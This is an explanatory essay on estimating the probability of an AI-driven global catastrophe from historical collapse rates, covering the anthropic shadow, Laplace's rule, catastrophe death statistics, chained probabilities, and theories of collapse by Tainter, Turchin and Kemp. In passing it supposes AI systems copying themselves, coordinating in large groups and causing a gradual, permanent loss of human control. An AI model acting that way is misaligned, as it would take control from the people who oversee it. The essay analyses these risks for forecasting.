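A defender of the anthropic shadow could reply that our survival should not count as evidence, because we had to survive to ask the question. Thomas responds with an example in which Jack lives on Earth and Jill lives on Mars, where Earth's volcanoes never endangered her. When Jill studies Earth's history, she can clearly treat the long survival of its inhabitants as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack can know everything about that history that Jill knows. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack, and it is hard to see how he could learn anything about volcanoes from that.

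Thomas also explains why the comparison with ordinary survivorship bias is misleading. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, their long lives are no evidence for the diet, because the researcher would have found centenarians whether or not it worked. If the researcher had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had lived to 100, the evidence would be strong. Nobody picked Earth from a set of planets because its inhabitants had survived, so the first case is not automatically the right comparison.

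The argument depends on a disputed question in philosophy. A fatal eruption changes how many people ever live, and some theories hold that one's own existence is evidence about how many people there are. On such a theory, Jack and Jill might both have to reason differently from someone flipping a coin. Thomas rejects this for ordinary judgements of chance but expects the point to be controversial. Still, it would be odd if statisticians had to choose among these theories before estimating the bias of a coin. Without a strong reason to adopt such a theory, a forecaster should not multiply historical frequencies by 5.5 or any similar factor.

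Some people who accept the anthropic shadow doubt that it makes much practical difference. Alexey Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, estimates that it shortens the expected future of a habitable Earth by a factor of ten to a hundred in most plausible cases, which would still leave millions of years. Turchin worries more about a possibility that depends on the shadow being real, which is that a natural catastrophe may be long overdue and a small human action could set it off.

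### What 200,000 years of survival can show

Humanity has survived for at least 200,000 years, so there are no human extinctions to count and its full lifespan is unknown. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this record to estimate how high the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes could be. It assumes that the risk is constant over time, as in the simplest model of state lifespans. A rate of one in 87,000 a year would have given humanity a one-in-ten chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the true rate is probably lower. A rate of one in 14,000 would have given it about one chance in a million, so the paper treats rates above that as almost impossible. Starting instead from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the one-in-ten bound to one in 870,000.

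This method needs no list of hazards, so it also covers undiscovered natural dangers. The obvious objection is the anthropic shadow. A species may need a very long time to become capable of studying its own past. If so, any species that did would find a long history, however dangerous its world was.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with four models of how a species reaches that stage. In the simplest, it happens through a chance event that is equally likely in any year. The bias then weakens the bounds by less than a factor of two, even if the event would normally take billions of years. This is because if extinction were very common, the few species that became observers would have done so unusually quickly, and they would see a shorter past than humans do.

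The bias becomes severe only if observers could almost never have appeared early, for instance because the process that produces them always takes a fixed period of nearly 200,000 years. The authors find this implausible, partly because some groups in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread elsewhere. Their bounds were also consistent with evidence less likely to be biased by human survival, including the extinction rates of other mammals and the frequency of mass extinctions.

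Thomas thinks the correction was unnecessary because it takes as given that humans became observers, and so discards the information that they survived long enough to do so. When Thomas includes all the evidence, the estimates return to their original values, even in the model with a fixed waiting time. The two papers disagree about the theory but support the same low figure for natural extinction.

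That figure does not extend to AI, because the bounds apply only to risks that have stayed constant or declined over human history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues name artificial general intelligence among the technologies that could bring new risks. To show how new risks can exceed the bounds, they use the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If a nuclear war had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing extinction, the extinction risk that year would have been more than four times their most cautious bound on annual natural risk.

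### Regional collapses and a global one

The anthropic shadow has almost no effect on the record of collapsed states. When the Hittite Empire fell, Egyptian and Assyrian scribes went on writing. When the southern Maya cities emptied, people elsewhere were unaffected, and archaeologists later found the ruins. Q was practically 1 for the world as a whole, so the expected frequency in the record is P. Any gaps in the Hittite archives are a problem of missing records, not of observer survival.

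Even a worldwide collapse would mostly escape the anthropic shadow if it had happened long ago and left survivors. Their descendants would have had centuries to recover and would have found abandoned cities on every continent, so we can be confident that no such collapse occurred in the past 5,000 years. But for most of that time there was no single world economy to collapse, so this is weak evidence about the present one.

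The dispute matters more for recent dangers. A full-scale nuclear war in 1962 might have left very few people with the time or data to study base rates. Someone who accepts the anthropic shadow will therefore hesitate to treat the absence of a global collapse since 1945 as strong evidence that the risk is low. On Thomas's view, those years count as evidence without any correction for survivorship.

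Taken at face value, the 81 years from 1945 to 2026 without a global collapse are weak evidence that the risk is low. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' method for analyzing 200,000 years of human history can exclude risks that would have left less than a one-in-ten chance of avoiding collapse. Over 81 years, that excludes only risks above about 2.8 percent a year. A constant risk just below that would still give about a 94 percent chance of a global collapse within a century. Advanced AI has existed for much less time than nuclear weapons, so the lack of an AI catastrophe so far is even weaker evidence.

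## Can a rate of past collapse be turned into a probability of AI catastrophe?

Researchers have calculated the yearly risk of collapse for individual premodern states, but an AI catastrophe would be worldwide. To estimate its probability from those figures, a forecaster needs to know how likely many states are to collapse together and how much of that risk comes from AI. Lists of state lifespans contain neither number, so some forecasters start instead from the absence of any global collapse so far, or from past events that killed a large share of humanity.

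### From one state to many

A state with a hazard rate of 0.5 percent a year, close to the estimates for premodern empires, has a 4.9 percent chance of ending within a decade (1 − 0.995¹⁰). This rate can be used in a model where the world consists of ten such states and a global collapse means all ten end in the same decade. The model treats every ending as a collapse, although many were only a change of dynasty.

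If the ten states are independent, the chance of a global collapse is 0.049¹⁰, or about 8 in 100 trillion. If they always fall together, it is 4.9 percent, more than 600 billion times as high. Both assumptions are compatible with the same hazard rate.

The truth is presumably somewhere in between, but lifespans don't show where. Suppose each decade brings a 1 percent chance of a shock that ends every state, and that states otherwise fail independently at a rate of 3.9 percent a decade. Each state's total risk is still 4.9 percent, so the lifespans would have the same distribution as before. But the chance that all ten end in a given decade is now 1 percent, almost entirely because of the shock.

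End dates are more useful than lifespans here because they can show whether several states fell at about the same time, as they did in the Late Bronze Age. But experts' dates for the end of a single state can differ by centuries. And a worldwide shock that came once in a thousand years would have happened only about five times since the first states formed, which leaves very few cases for estimating a rate.

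Nuclear engineers have a similar problem with backup equipment. Suppose a power plant has two emergency generators, and each fails to start one time in 100. If the failures were independent, both would fail one time in 10,000. But the same crew may maintain both generators, and one bad procedure could disable both. *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure*, a 2018 report from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, warns that analysts who neglect such dependencies may underestimate the risk. Under the commission's rules, analysts can't rule out a shared cause just because the backup passes a test after the first generator fails. By the same reasoning, Egypt's survival of the Bronze Age crisis doesn't show that its fate was independent of the Hittites'.

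The commission can estimate how often shared causes occur from the operating records of many plants. Archaeologists have some evidence of how closely the rise and fall of different societies were linked, but it is much less direct.

Freeman, Baggio and colleagues (2018), in *Synchronization of energy consumption by human societies throughout the Holocene*, used radiocarbon dates from ancient rubbish to estimate how much energy people consumed over the past 10,000 years. Their records came from the western United States, the British Isles, Australia and northern Chile. Short-term rises and falls in different places often matched, more closely within a continent than between continents. The same was true of energy statistics from Canada and seven western European countries since 1880. The team suggests that trade, migration and war tied neighbouring societies together. The long-term trends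 in the radiocarbon records were also correlated, at 0.79 on average, but this mostly reflects growth in energy use everywhere, so it is poor evidence that societies would collapse together.

In *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* (2024), Wirtz, Antunes and colleagues used almost 179,000 radiocarbon dates to study population growth between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago. On all six inhabited continents, growth sped up and slowed down in cycles of roughly four to eight centuries. Europe and South America, which had no contact with each other, were in the same phase 80 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance. Wirtz and colleagues attribute this to changes in the sun's activity, which may have made the climate more or less stable. Freeman and colleagues, however, had found almost no relation between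 solar energy and human energy consumption.

In Wirtz and colleagues' study, a "bust" is a period when growth fell below its long-term trend, which need not mean that anything collapsed. One European bust, for example, was a period of stagnation. Growth in smaller regions within Europe mostly rose and fell independently, and it was synchronized across nearly the whole continent only twice in 6,000 years.

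The disagreement about causes matters for a forecast. If trade and migration synchronize societies, today's much denser connections should have made them more correlated, so figures from prehistory would be too low. If solar activity synchronizes them, we have no reason to expect that increase.

Even a modest correlation greatly reduces the safety that comes from having many separate units. Hamilton and Walker (2026), in *Demographic synchrony increases volatility and extinction risk in human populations*, studied more than 200 indigenous populations in the Brazilian Amazon. Growth was steadier in larger populations, but by less than one would expect if each person's survival and reproduction were independent of everyone else's. In their model, the variance of the growth rate in a population of N people is:

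Var(r) = (s²/N) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Here s² is the variance of one person's contribution to growth, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two people. The population therefore fluctuates as if it contained only N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ] independent people. The study is about individuals, but the same arithmetic applies to states. With 200 states and a correlation of 0.1, the world would be about as well diversified as one with ten independent states, and adding more states would hardly diversify it further.

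Even the correlation between pairs of states doesn't determine how likely they all are to fall at once. In the example with the 1 percent shock, the correlation between any two states is about 0.2. If the danger instead varied smoothly from decade to decade, following a beta distribution, the same correlation would imply only about a 0.01 percent chance that all ten end together. A forecaster would need to know how common the worst decades are, and there are fewer examples of those than of any others.

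### Estimating from zero collapses

A forecaster can avoid the problem of correlation by treating the world as a single case. No worldwide collapse of civilization has ever happened, but that doesn't make the risk zero. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule that applies to such cases. If an event has occurred S times in n trials, the rule puts the probability that it occurs in the next trial at:

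(S + 1) / (n + 2)

With no global collapses, S is zero and the formula becomes 1/(n + 2). States have existed for about 500 decades, which gives 1/502, or 0.2 percent a decade. A forecaster might instead start counting in 1945, when the first nuclear weapons created a new way for civilization to end quickly. Eight decades have passed since then, so the formula gives 1/10, or 10 percent a decade.

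Laplace's rule is an application of Bayesian statistics, in which a forecaster starts with a prior distribution (how likely they think each possible value of the risk is) and updates it on the evidence. Laplace's prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every risk between 0 and 100 percent as equally likely. It has the same effect as adding two imaginary decades to the record, one with a collapse and one without. Another common prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), is like adding one imaginary decade with half a collapse, so the estimate becomes 0.5/(n + 1).

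| Start of the count | Decades without a global collapse | Risk per decade, Beta(1, 1) | Risk per decade, Beta(0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First states, about 5,000 years ago | 500 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1500 | 53 | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| 1800 | 23 | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| 1945 | 8 | 10% | 5.6% |

Switching between these priors changes the estimate by a factor of about two, while moving the starting date from the first states to 1945 changes it by a factor of about 50. When an event has never happened, the estimate is roughly proportional to one divided by the number of trials, so it depends almost entirely on how long a period the forecaster counts. Forecasters can't settle the starting date from the historical record, because it depends on when the world became similar enough to today's for its survival to count as evidence about the present.

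The choice of prior still matters. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that priors intended to be neutral can lead to conflicting estimates when an event has not yet been observed. In one example, none of the first 167 patients given a new contrast agent (a substance used in medical scans) had a serious reaction. Under Laplace's prior, there is a 95 percent chance that the risk is below 1.8 percent, but other supposedly neutral priors can bring that limit arbitrarily close to zero. The range is much wider for a sample as small as eight decades.

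Winkler and colleagues recommend using a prior that reflects what is already known. In their example, an older medical agent caused serious reactions in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, so that rate is a sensible first guess for the new one. There is no older global civilization whose failure rate could serve as a first guess for ours.

The length of a trial can also affect the result. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine a region with ten years of records and no earthquakes. Treating the decade as one trial gives a 33 percent chance of an earthquake in the next decade, while treating it as ten yearly trials gives 48 percent. They propose a formula that doesn't depend on the unit. After T years without an event, the probability of another t years without one is:

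1 / (1 + t/T)

For the 81 years since 1945, this gives an 11 percent chance of a global collapse in the next decade, close to the 10 percent from Laplace's rule. The unit of time therefore matters little here, but the starting date still matters a lot because it determines T. Someone could argue that the relevant period began with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. T would then be four years, and the chance of a global collapse within a decade would be 71 percent. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using their formula when the observation period is much shorter than the forecast period, or when there are good reasons to expect a long wait.

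Laplace's rule also starts from the very pessimistic assumption that an event has a 50 percent chance of happening in the first trial. Applied to the decades after 1945, it implies that people then should have expected a 50 percent chance of global collapse within ten years and an 89 percent chance within eighty. Some people at the time may have been that gloomy about nuclear weapons, but the rule would have given the same figures for any event that had never happened.

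Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, ran into both problems in estimating when AI would match people at virtually all cognitive tasks. Laplace's rule with yearly trials gave a 20 percent chance of this happening by 2036 if the count started in 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun. Starting in 2000 raised the estimate to 43 percent, and starting in 1800 lowered it to 7 percent.

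Davidson's remedy is to choose the probability for the first trial from background knowledge. If that probability is 1/N, and the prior includes one imaginary success, the estimate after n trials without an event is 1/(N + n). Suppose a forecaster thinks a global collapse had a one-in-100 chance of happening in the first decade. Counting from 1945 then gives a risk of 0.9 percent a decade, and counting from the first states gives 0.17 percent. The starting date now makes less than a sixfold difference instead of a 50-fold one. However, the figure from 1945 still mostly reflects the forecaster's original estimate, because eight decades without a collapse barely change it.

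A trial can be something other than a period of time. *A toy model for technological existential risk*, for example, applies Laplace's rule by treating each invention as a trial, and no invention has yet destroyed humanity.

### Counting catastrophes by deaths

A forecaster who also counts smaller disasters has some events to work with. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, took this approach in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* (2023). He measures disasters by the share of humanity they killed, whether or not any state ended.

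Steinhardt combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, and kept the events that killed at least 0.1 percent of the people alive when they began. These 85 events were 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, six cases of forced labour and three natural disasters. Seventeen of them killed at least 1 percent of humanity in less than a decade. Eight of the 17 were famines, five were wars and four were epidemics. Eleven of the 17 have happened since 1500, a rate of about 2 percent a year.

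Among events that killed at least 1 percent of humanity, frequency was roughly inversely proportional to severity, so an event ten times as deadly was about a tenth as common. If r is the share of humanity killed, the yearly rate is approximately:

0.0002 / r

For events that kill 10 percent of humanity, which today would be more than 800 million people, the rate is 0.2 percent a year, or one every five centuries. That gives about a 5 percent chance of such an event over 25 years.

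The rate of 2 percent a year is based on eleven events. The rate of 0.2 percent depends much more on the fitted relation, because at that rate only about one event would have happened since 1500. Steinhardt does not extend the relation to the most extreme events, and it can't hold for them. If it did, something would kill everyone about once every 5,000 years, and humanity would have had practically no chance of surviving for 200,000 years.

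Other curves give very different estimates for the most extreme events. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* describes an analysis that fitted 111 types of distribution to war deaths between 1816 and 2014 and found an astronomically low yearly chance of a war causing human extinction. No recorded war came close to killing everyone, so the result depends heavily on the chosen curve's shape beyond the data.

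Steinhardt thinks reporting bias is very likely. The recorded rate of catastrophes rises in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even for famines, which better technology should have made less common. At most six of the 17 deadliest events took place before 1500, so starting the count in the year 1 instead of 1500 would lower the rate from about 2 percent a year to 0.8 percent or less. Missing records are a more plausible explanation for the lower early rate than a safer ancient world, so 1500 is a reasonable place to start. The starting date matters far less here than for Laplace's rule, because there are events to count.

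The risk may also have fallen recently. The first half of the twentieth century had nine famines and five major wars that met the 0.1 percent threshold, and the second half had one famine and one such war. Steinhardt hopes that improvements in food production will last, but worries that the relative peace under American leadership may be ending. Catastrophes may also depend more on economic growth than on the passage of time. World output has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did in the previous nineteen centuries, so if that is right, we should expect many more catastrophes per decade now. Steinhardt sees no sign of this in the data but thinks the question needs more work.

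None of the 85 events involved AI. To account for it, Steinhardt adds 10 percentage points to the 5 percent chance of losing a tenth of humanity within 25 years, based on a comparison of AI with the causes of earlier catastrophes and extinctions. AI systems can copy themselves, as pathogens do, and could learn to coordinate in larger groups than people can. They might also cause political unrest by putting people out of work. Steinhardt acknowledges some reassuring points too, including that no earlier technology directly caused a catastrophe on this scale and that AI could help prevent famines.

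This is a sensible way to use a base rate, because it keeps the historical estimate separate from the judgement about AI. But the 10 percentage points for AI, two-thirds of the combined 15 percent, are a judgement that the post doesn't derive from the data. Steinhardt left their justification to a later post. A reader could accept every historical figure in the study and still put AI's contribution at 1 percent or 40 percent.

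### A chain of conditional probabilities

A forecaster can see which parts of an estimate need evidence from outside history by dividing an AI catastrophe into four events:

- B: people build and deploy dangerous AI systems.
- S: those systems cause a severe shock.
- W: the shock spreads worldwide.
- F: recovery fails.

The probability that all four happen is:

P(B) × P(S | B) × P(W | B, S) × P(F | B, S, W)

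The vertical bar means "given that". The first three events together amount to a global catastrophe, and the fourth makes it existential. In Sienicki and Sienicki's formula, the first three correspond to P(C), the probability of a civilization-scale catastrophe involving AI, and the fourth corresponds roughly to 1 − Q. The chain leaves out disasters that involve no severe shock, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human control.

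The history of collapse has no bearing on whether people will build and deploy dangerous AI systems, which depends on the technology, what companies release and what governments allow. History also helps little in estimating whether such systems would cause a severe shock, because no past shock came from a comparable technology. The causes of past collapses may suggest which kinds of damage would be most serious, but not how likely AI is to cause them.

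There is more evidence about how shocks spread. The Bronze Age palaces fell within decades of each other, and research on synchrony gives some idea of how closely changes in distant societies coincided. *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin* describes a decline among Neolithic farmers. Pollen shows forest growing back in the Paris Basin between 2900 and 2500 BCE, probably on abandoned fields and pastures. Similar regrowth peaked around 3100 BCE in southern Sweden and between 3000 and 2800 BCE on the Danish island of Zealand. The decline reached several parts of Europe, but the dates are spread over centuries. Cases like this can show that trouble sometimes affects a whole region, but they provide little evidence of how far or how fast a shock from AI would spread.

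History is most useful for estimating the chance of recovery. According to *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe*, the populations of many regions rose and fell repeatedly from the Neolithic into the Bronze Age, but the overall trend was upward. Together with the slow recoveries of Greece, southern Britain and the southern Maya lowlands, this suggests that people usually rebuild, though often not for many generations. But these collapses were all regional, and the chain requires the probability that recovery fails after a worldwide collapse, when there might be no intact societies to help.

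Even if history could settle the last two links, putting the chance of worldwide spread at 30 percent and the chance of failed recovery at 10 percent, this would show only that the probability of an existential catastrophe by this route is at most 3 percent, the product of the two. The overall probability would still depend on the chance that people deploy dangerous systems and that these cause a severe shock. The collapse record could not show whether that chance is 50 percent, which would make the overall probability 1.5 percent, or 1 percent, which would make it 0.03 percent.

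The first two links therefore need another kind of evidence. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024) reviewed methods of quantifying existential risk and found that no single method was best. They recommended wider use of structured expert judgement, including the Delphi technique, in which experts make estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own.

Winkler and colleagues use a medical case to argue against choosing a high figure to be on the safe side when a link is very uncertain. A newborn, Casey, tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had previously given about 13,000 correct negative results. Using a cautious upper limit for the test's false-positive rate, instead of the average of the researchers' probability distribution for that rate, lowered the estimated chance that she had the disorder from 5.3 percent to 1.8 percent. In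 the AI chain, high figures would instead make catastrophe look too likely, and the error would compound. If the best estimate for each of the four links were 10 percent, using 50 percent for all of them would raise the result from 0.01 percent to about 6 percent.

Multiplying average probabilities can also make the result too low, because the links may share a cause. The NRC describes how the chance that one safety system fails during an accident can depend on whether earlier systems worked. Similarly, if an AI system is powerful enough to cause a severe shock, that shock might also be more likely to spread and harder to recover from. Suppose that people are certain to deploy dangerous systems, which are equally likely to turn out weak or strong. Each of the remaining three links has a probability of 10 percent if the systems are weak and 50 percent if they are strong. The chance of all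 three is 0.1 percent in the weak case and 12.5 percent in the strong one, or 6.3 percent on average. Multiplying the three links' average probabilities of 30 percent would give only 2.7 percent.

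## Do the causes of past collapses have counterparts in AI?

Four explanations that scholars have given for past collapses might carry over to AI: organization that uses more resources than it returns, competition among elites, extraction by the powerful, and failures that spread between connected societies. Research on AI contributes a fifth idea, that a society can hand over so many tasks that it loses control of its direction. The economist Arpit Gupta has recently looked for this loss of control in Roman history.

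### Complexity that no longer pays

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), Tainter explains collapse in terms of costs and benefits. Societies solve problems by adding officials, soldiers, specialists and public works, all of which they have to pay for. They tend to use the cheapest effective solutions first, so later additions bring less benefit for the same cost. Eventually a society has to spend more and more to maintain its existing conditions. Taxes rise, reserves shrink, and a growing number of people would be better off without the state. The society may then collapse after a drought or invasion that it could once have survived.

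Suppose, with invented figures, that an amount C of complexity brings a benefit of 20√C and costs C to maintain. The surplus is:

20√C − C

The surplus peaks at 100, when C is 100. If the society keeps adding officials, the surplus falls to 75 when C is 225 and to zero when C is 400, leaving nothing for an emergency.

Rome is one of Tainter's main cases. Early conquests paid for themselves, and after seizing the Macedonian treasury in 167 BCE Rome stopped collecting direct tax from its citizens in Italy. Once expansion ended, the empire had to support its garrisons and officials from each year's harvest. *Resource Depletion and the End of Empires IV* describes a similar shortage, in which emperors justified their rule through conquests and enormous building projects until the resources for both ran out. It interprets Caracalla's grant of citizenship to all free men in 212 as a way to tax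 more people. Emperors also reduced the silver in their silver coins from nearly 100 percent under Augustus to a few percent by about 270.

This is good evidence that the government was short of money, but a government can run short for many reasons. To test Tainter's explanation, historians would have to measure how complex the empire was and how much benefit each addition brought, and nobody has a good way to do that. The eastern half of the empire had the same kind of enlarged army and bureaucracy in the fourth century, yet it outlasted the western half by a thousand years. Tainter accepts that new technology can raise the returns on complexity. Coal and oil supplied the energy for a degree of complexity that no agrarian state could have sustained.

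Tainter's book long predates modern AI, so applying its theory to AI is an inference. The inference could go either way, because AI could make a society richer while it works but more fragile if it fails. In the example above, suppose AI halves the cost of maintaining complexity. The most profitable level of C rises from 100 to 400, and the surplus doubles to 200. If the AI systems then stopped working and people had to run the same organization at the old cost, the surplus would fall to zero.

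A society that relied on AI would be more fragile if people could no longer do the work themselves. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, even before it can do so. The paper also says that administrative decisions could become too complex for people to review without more AI. The eastern Roman Empire survived the loss of its richest provinces in the seventh century partly by running a smaller and cheaper state. A society that had forgotten how to run a simpler administration might not be able to do the same.

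### Too many people for too few positions

Structural-demographic theory explains revolutions and civil wars by pressures that build up over generations. Peter Turchin, in *Work on Structural-Demographic Theory*, identifies three: falling living standards for most people, an oversupply of elites, and a weakening state. (Turchin, a complexity scientist, is a different person from the Alexey Turchin who wrote about the anthropic shadow.)

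The process begins when wages stagnate and more of the economy's income goes to the rich, an arrangement Turchin calls the "wealth pump". More families can then afford to compete for elite positions. According to a summary by the Hoover Institution, the number of positions with real power stays more or less fixed, so some aspirants fail, and they turn popular resentment against the established order. A World That Just Might Work (2025), which includes an interview with Turchin, compares the competition to a game of musical chairs. If 150 aspirants compete for 100 positions, 50 are left frustrated. If the number of aspirants doubles to 300, the number left frustrated quadruples to 200.

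Bennett (2022), in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, used a version of the theory to simulate Europe, Asia and North Africa between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE. Each simulated state has farmers and a small warrior elite. A state takes land from a neighbour when it can send 20 percent more warriors to the border region than the neighbour can. When rivals or distance stop it from expanding, its warrior population keeps growing. Once the warriors in any region reach 85 percent of the number the land can support, the state splits into two factions and a civil war begins.

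Across 32 runs, the model explained 73 percent of the variation in where large states existed during those three thousand years. About 30 percent of the simulated states ended in an internal crisis of this kind, and neighbours annexed the rest. The largest empires all ended in internal crises, since few rivals were strong enough to conquer them. An isolated state that started with a small population lasted about 500 years. The states that emerged from its civil war lasted only about 200 years, because they started with more people and so filled up sooner.

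The simulation shows that elite competition could have produced a map much like the real one, but not that real states fell this way, because Bennett built the rule about civil war into the model. Bennett also reports that an earlier model by Turchin and others, in which states gained and lost cooperative traits at random, explained up to 65 percent of the same variation without any population-driven collapse. Two very different accounts of why states end can therefore fit the map almost equally well.

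Evidence from modern states is mixed. Factionalism was the most dangerous condition in the Political Instability Task Force's model, which fits the theory, but inequality did not improve the model's forecasts. Compact's *End Times*, a review of Turchin's book of that name, questions one of the book's examples, the Egyptian uprising of 2011. Hosni Mubarak's government had greatly expanded the universities without providing jobs for the graduates, and underemployed graduates were prominent in the protests. But they were allied with far more rural religious Muslims, so it isn't clear that the graduates were decisive. Persuasion's *There Is No Surplus Elite in America* calls the idea of elite overproduction in the United States "conceptually confused and empirically false".

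Turchin has applied the theory to AI in *When A.I. Comes for the Elites*, an essay written after the release of ChatGPT. He starts with horses, whose number in the United States fell from 21 million in 1900 to 3 million in 1960 as engines replaced them. This had no political consequences because horses have no social power. Men without college degrees had some power but lacked leaders who could organize them. Turchin thinks AI is more dangerous to political stability because it threatens people with advanced degrees, who have the skills and connections to challenge a government.

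Turchin worries most about lawyers, a group that has produced many revolutionaries, including Robespierre, Lenin and Castro. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per thousand people in 1970 and 4 in 2010. In 2020, some new law graduates started at around $190,000, but a larger group started at around $60,000, and many of them had heavy debts. Turchin cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44 percent of legal work. An article in Small Wars Journal (2025) takes up his argument and warns that mass unemployment among educated workers could be catastrophic for the United States.

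The parallel is fairly close, except that in Bennett's simulation the elite grows while its opportunities stay fixed, whereas AI would reduce the opportunities. With 150 aspirants, cutting the number of positions from 100 to 50 doubles the number of frustrated people from 50 to 100, and this increase could happen within a few years instead of several generations.

There is some evidence that AI will affect the people Turchin has in mind. Morgan Stanley economists found that nearly 70 percent of American workers in jobs highly exposed to AI had a bachelor's degree, compared with about 10 percent in the least exposed jobs (Fortune, 2026). Median pay was $97,000 in the first group and $46,000 in the second. However, the economists thought affluent households might be "safer than advertised" because of their investments. American household wealth had risen by about $21 trillion in two years,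 and directly held shares accounted for half of the increase. This is less reassuring about a recent graduate with $160,000 of debt than about a senior lawyer with a large portfolio. If AI raises share prices while reducing new graduates' pay, it could also strengthen the wealth pump.

In reply to a reader, Turchin agreed with one point against his forecast, that the number of young Americans in the age group most prone to unrest was already declining, though he did not consider age the most important factor. He also expects people to adapt to AI in the long run, after a destabilizing decade or so.

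Even if all of this is right, the theory predicts revolutions and civil wars within countries, and only about one in twenty of the crises in Hoyer and colleagues' database ended in collapse. Elite competition is therefore more plausible as a risk factor than as a complete path to worldwide catastrophe. It could leave governments too divided to manage AI.

### Extraction and the firms that build AI

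Kemp's theory in *Goliath's Curse* also gives inequality a central place, but it starts earlier, with how a few people came to dominate the rest. Dear Crisis' *Metacrisis Salon #9*, a summary of one of Kemp's talks, lists three things rulers needed: resources they could seize, such as stored grain; weapons a small group could monopolize, such as bronze swords; and "caged land" that people could not easily leave, such as a river valley surrounded by desert. Kemp calls the resulting societies "Goliaths". Their rulers take more and more from everyone else, which makes the population poorer and encourages rivals to fight over the proceeds. Eventually the society collapses after a shock that a fairer one might have survived.

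Kemp's best evidence concerns the effects of this extraction. Romans were short, for example, as one would expect if the state had harmed their health, though Harper attributes their short stature mainly to infectious disease. Evidence that extraction caused states to fall is harder to find, because Kemp's list of how long states lasted does not show why they ended, and inequality may have been growing just as often in states that survived.

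A commentary in Scoop, a New Zealand news outlet, goes further and rejects drawing any lessons about humanity's future from its past. It also dismisses Kemp's remedies as "progressive boilerplate, unworkable in a global society". The objection to learning from the past is too broad, because it would rule out every argument from mechanisms, including well-supported ones. But the commentary agrees with Kemp that past collapses were regional and often benefited most people, while one today would be global. That difference limits what anyone can infer from Kemp's theory, because part of the evidence for it is how well people did after a state fell.

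Kemp blames the risk from AI on the organizations that build it. In *‘Self-termination is most likely’*, an interview about the book, he argues that nuclear weapons, climate change and AI come from "a very small number of secretive, highly wealthy, powerful groups" competing for profit and power, rather than from human nature. His proposals, according to El Podcast's *From Rome to Right Now*, include curbing the political power of the rich and regulating AI and nuclear weapons. The economist Paul Krugman has similarly suggested that an existing oligarchy will steer AI in destructive directions.

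The Dear Crisis summary calls AI the most dangerous combination of the three ingredients so far. The ingredients might match AI in the following ways, although these details are an inference. Companies and governments can seize and store personal data much as early rulers seized grain. Only a few organizations can afford to train the most capable AI systems, and only a few might control large numbers of autonomous weapons. People would find it hard to escape surveillance that operated everywhere.

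This match better explains how AI could help someone dominate a society than how it could make one collapse. Surveillance and automated weapons would make rebellion harder, so a Goliath could last longer. The Dear Crisis summary also concludes that the danger is "lock-in" rather than collapse.

Kemp allows for both outcomes. Bacchus (2026) quotes a passage from the end of the book that ranks three possible futures. The most likely is self-termination, followed by "a world in chains" and then a world in which people bring the global Goliath under control. Kemp thinks the third is highly unlikely but worth fighting for. If exactly one of the three must happen, the ranking alone implies only that self-termination has a probability above one in three. Self-termination also includes nuclear war and environmental disaster, so even an exact figure for it would not be an estimate of the risk from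 AI.

### When connected systems fail together

In Cline's account of the Late Bronze Age, connected societies brought each other down, as palaces that relied on one another for metals also shared their troubles. Two processes can cause societies to fail together. In a cascade, one failure causes the next, as when a palace can no longer supply its trading partners. With a common cause, a single shock, such as a widespread drought, strikes many places at once.

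Cascades can be described with a simple formula. Suppose each failure causes R further failures on average. The expected total from a single initial failure is:

1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R)

If R is 0.5, one failure becomes two in total, on average. The total rises to ten if R is 0.9 and twenty if R is 0.95. Once R reaches 1, only the number of systems limits the average total. A small increase in dependence can therefore be disastrous when systems are already tightly connected, even if it would be harmless when they are loosely connected.

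The historical evidence for cascades is weak, because archaeologists can rarely tell which palace fell first. Connections can also protect a society. A region with a bad harvest can buy grain from its neighbours, and Somalia in the 1990s would have been worse off without food aid and money from abroad. More trade could therefore raise or lower R.

Modern computer systems provide clearer examples of both processes. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The crashes had a common cause, since every computer received the same file, and they led to cascades when airlines could not schedule crews and hospitals postponed treatment. AI was not responsible, but if thousands of companies rely on one AI model, a flaw in it could similarly affect all of them at once. *Dimensional Characterization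 and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also describes how deeply integrating AI into society could create a systemic weakness that no single system or event explains.

AI can also make the initial failures more common. CyberScoop reported in November 2026 that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to Nippon.com, Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, and many of the incidents are thought to involve AI. On December 5, Newsweek reported an FBI warning that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

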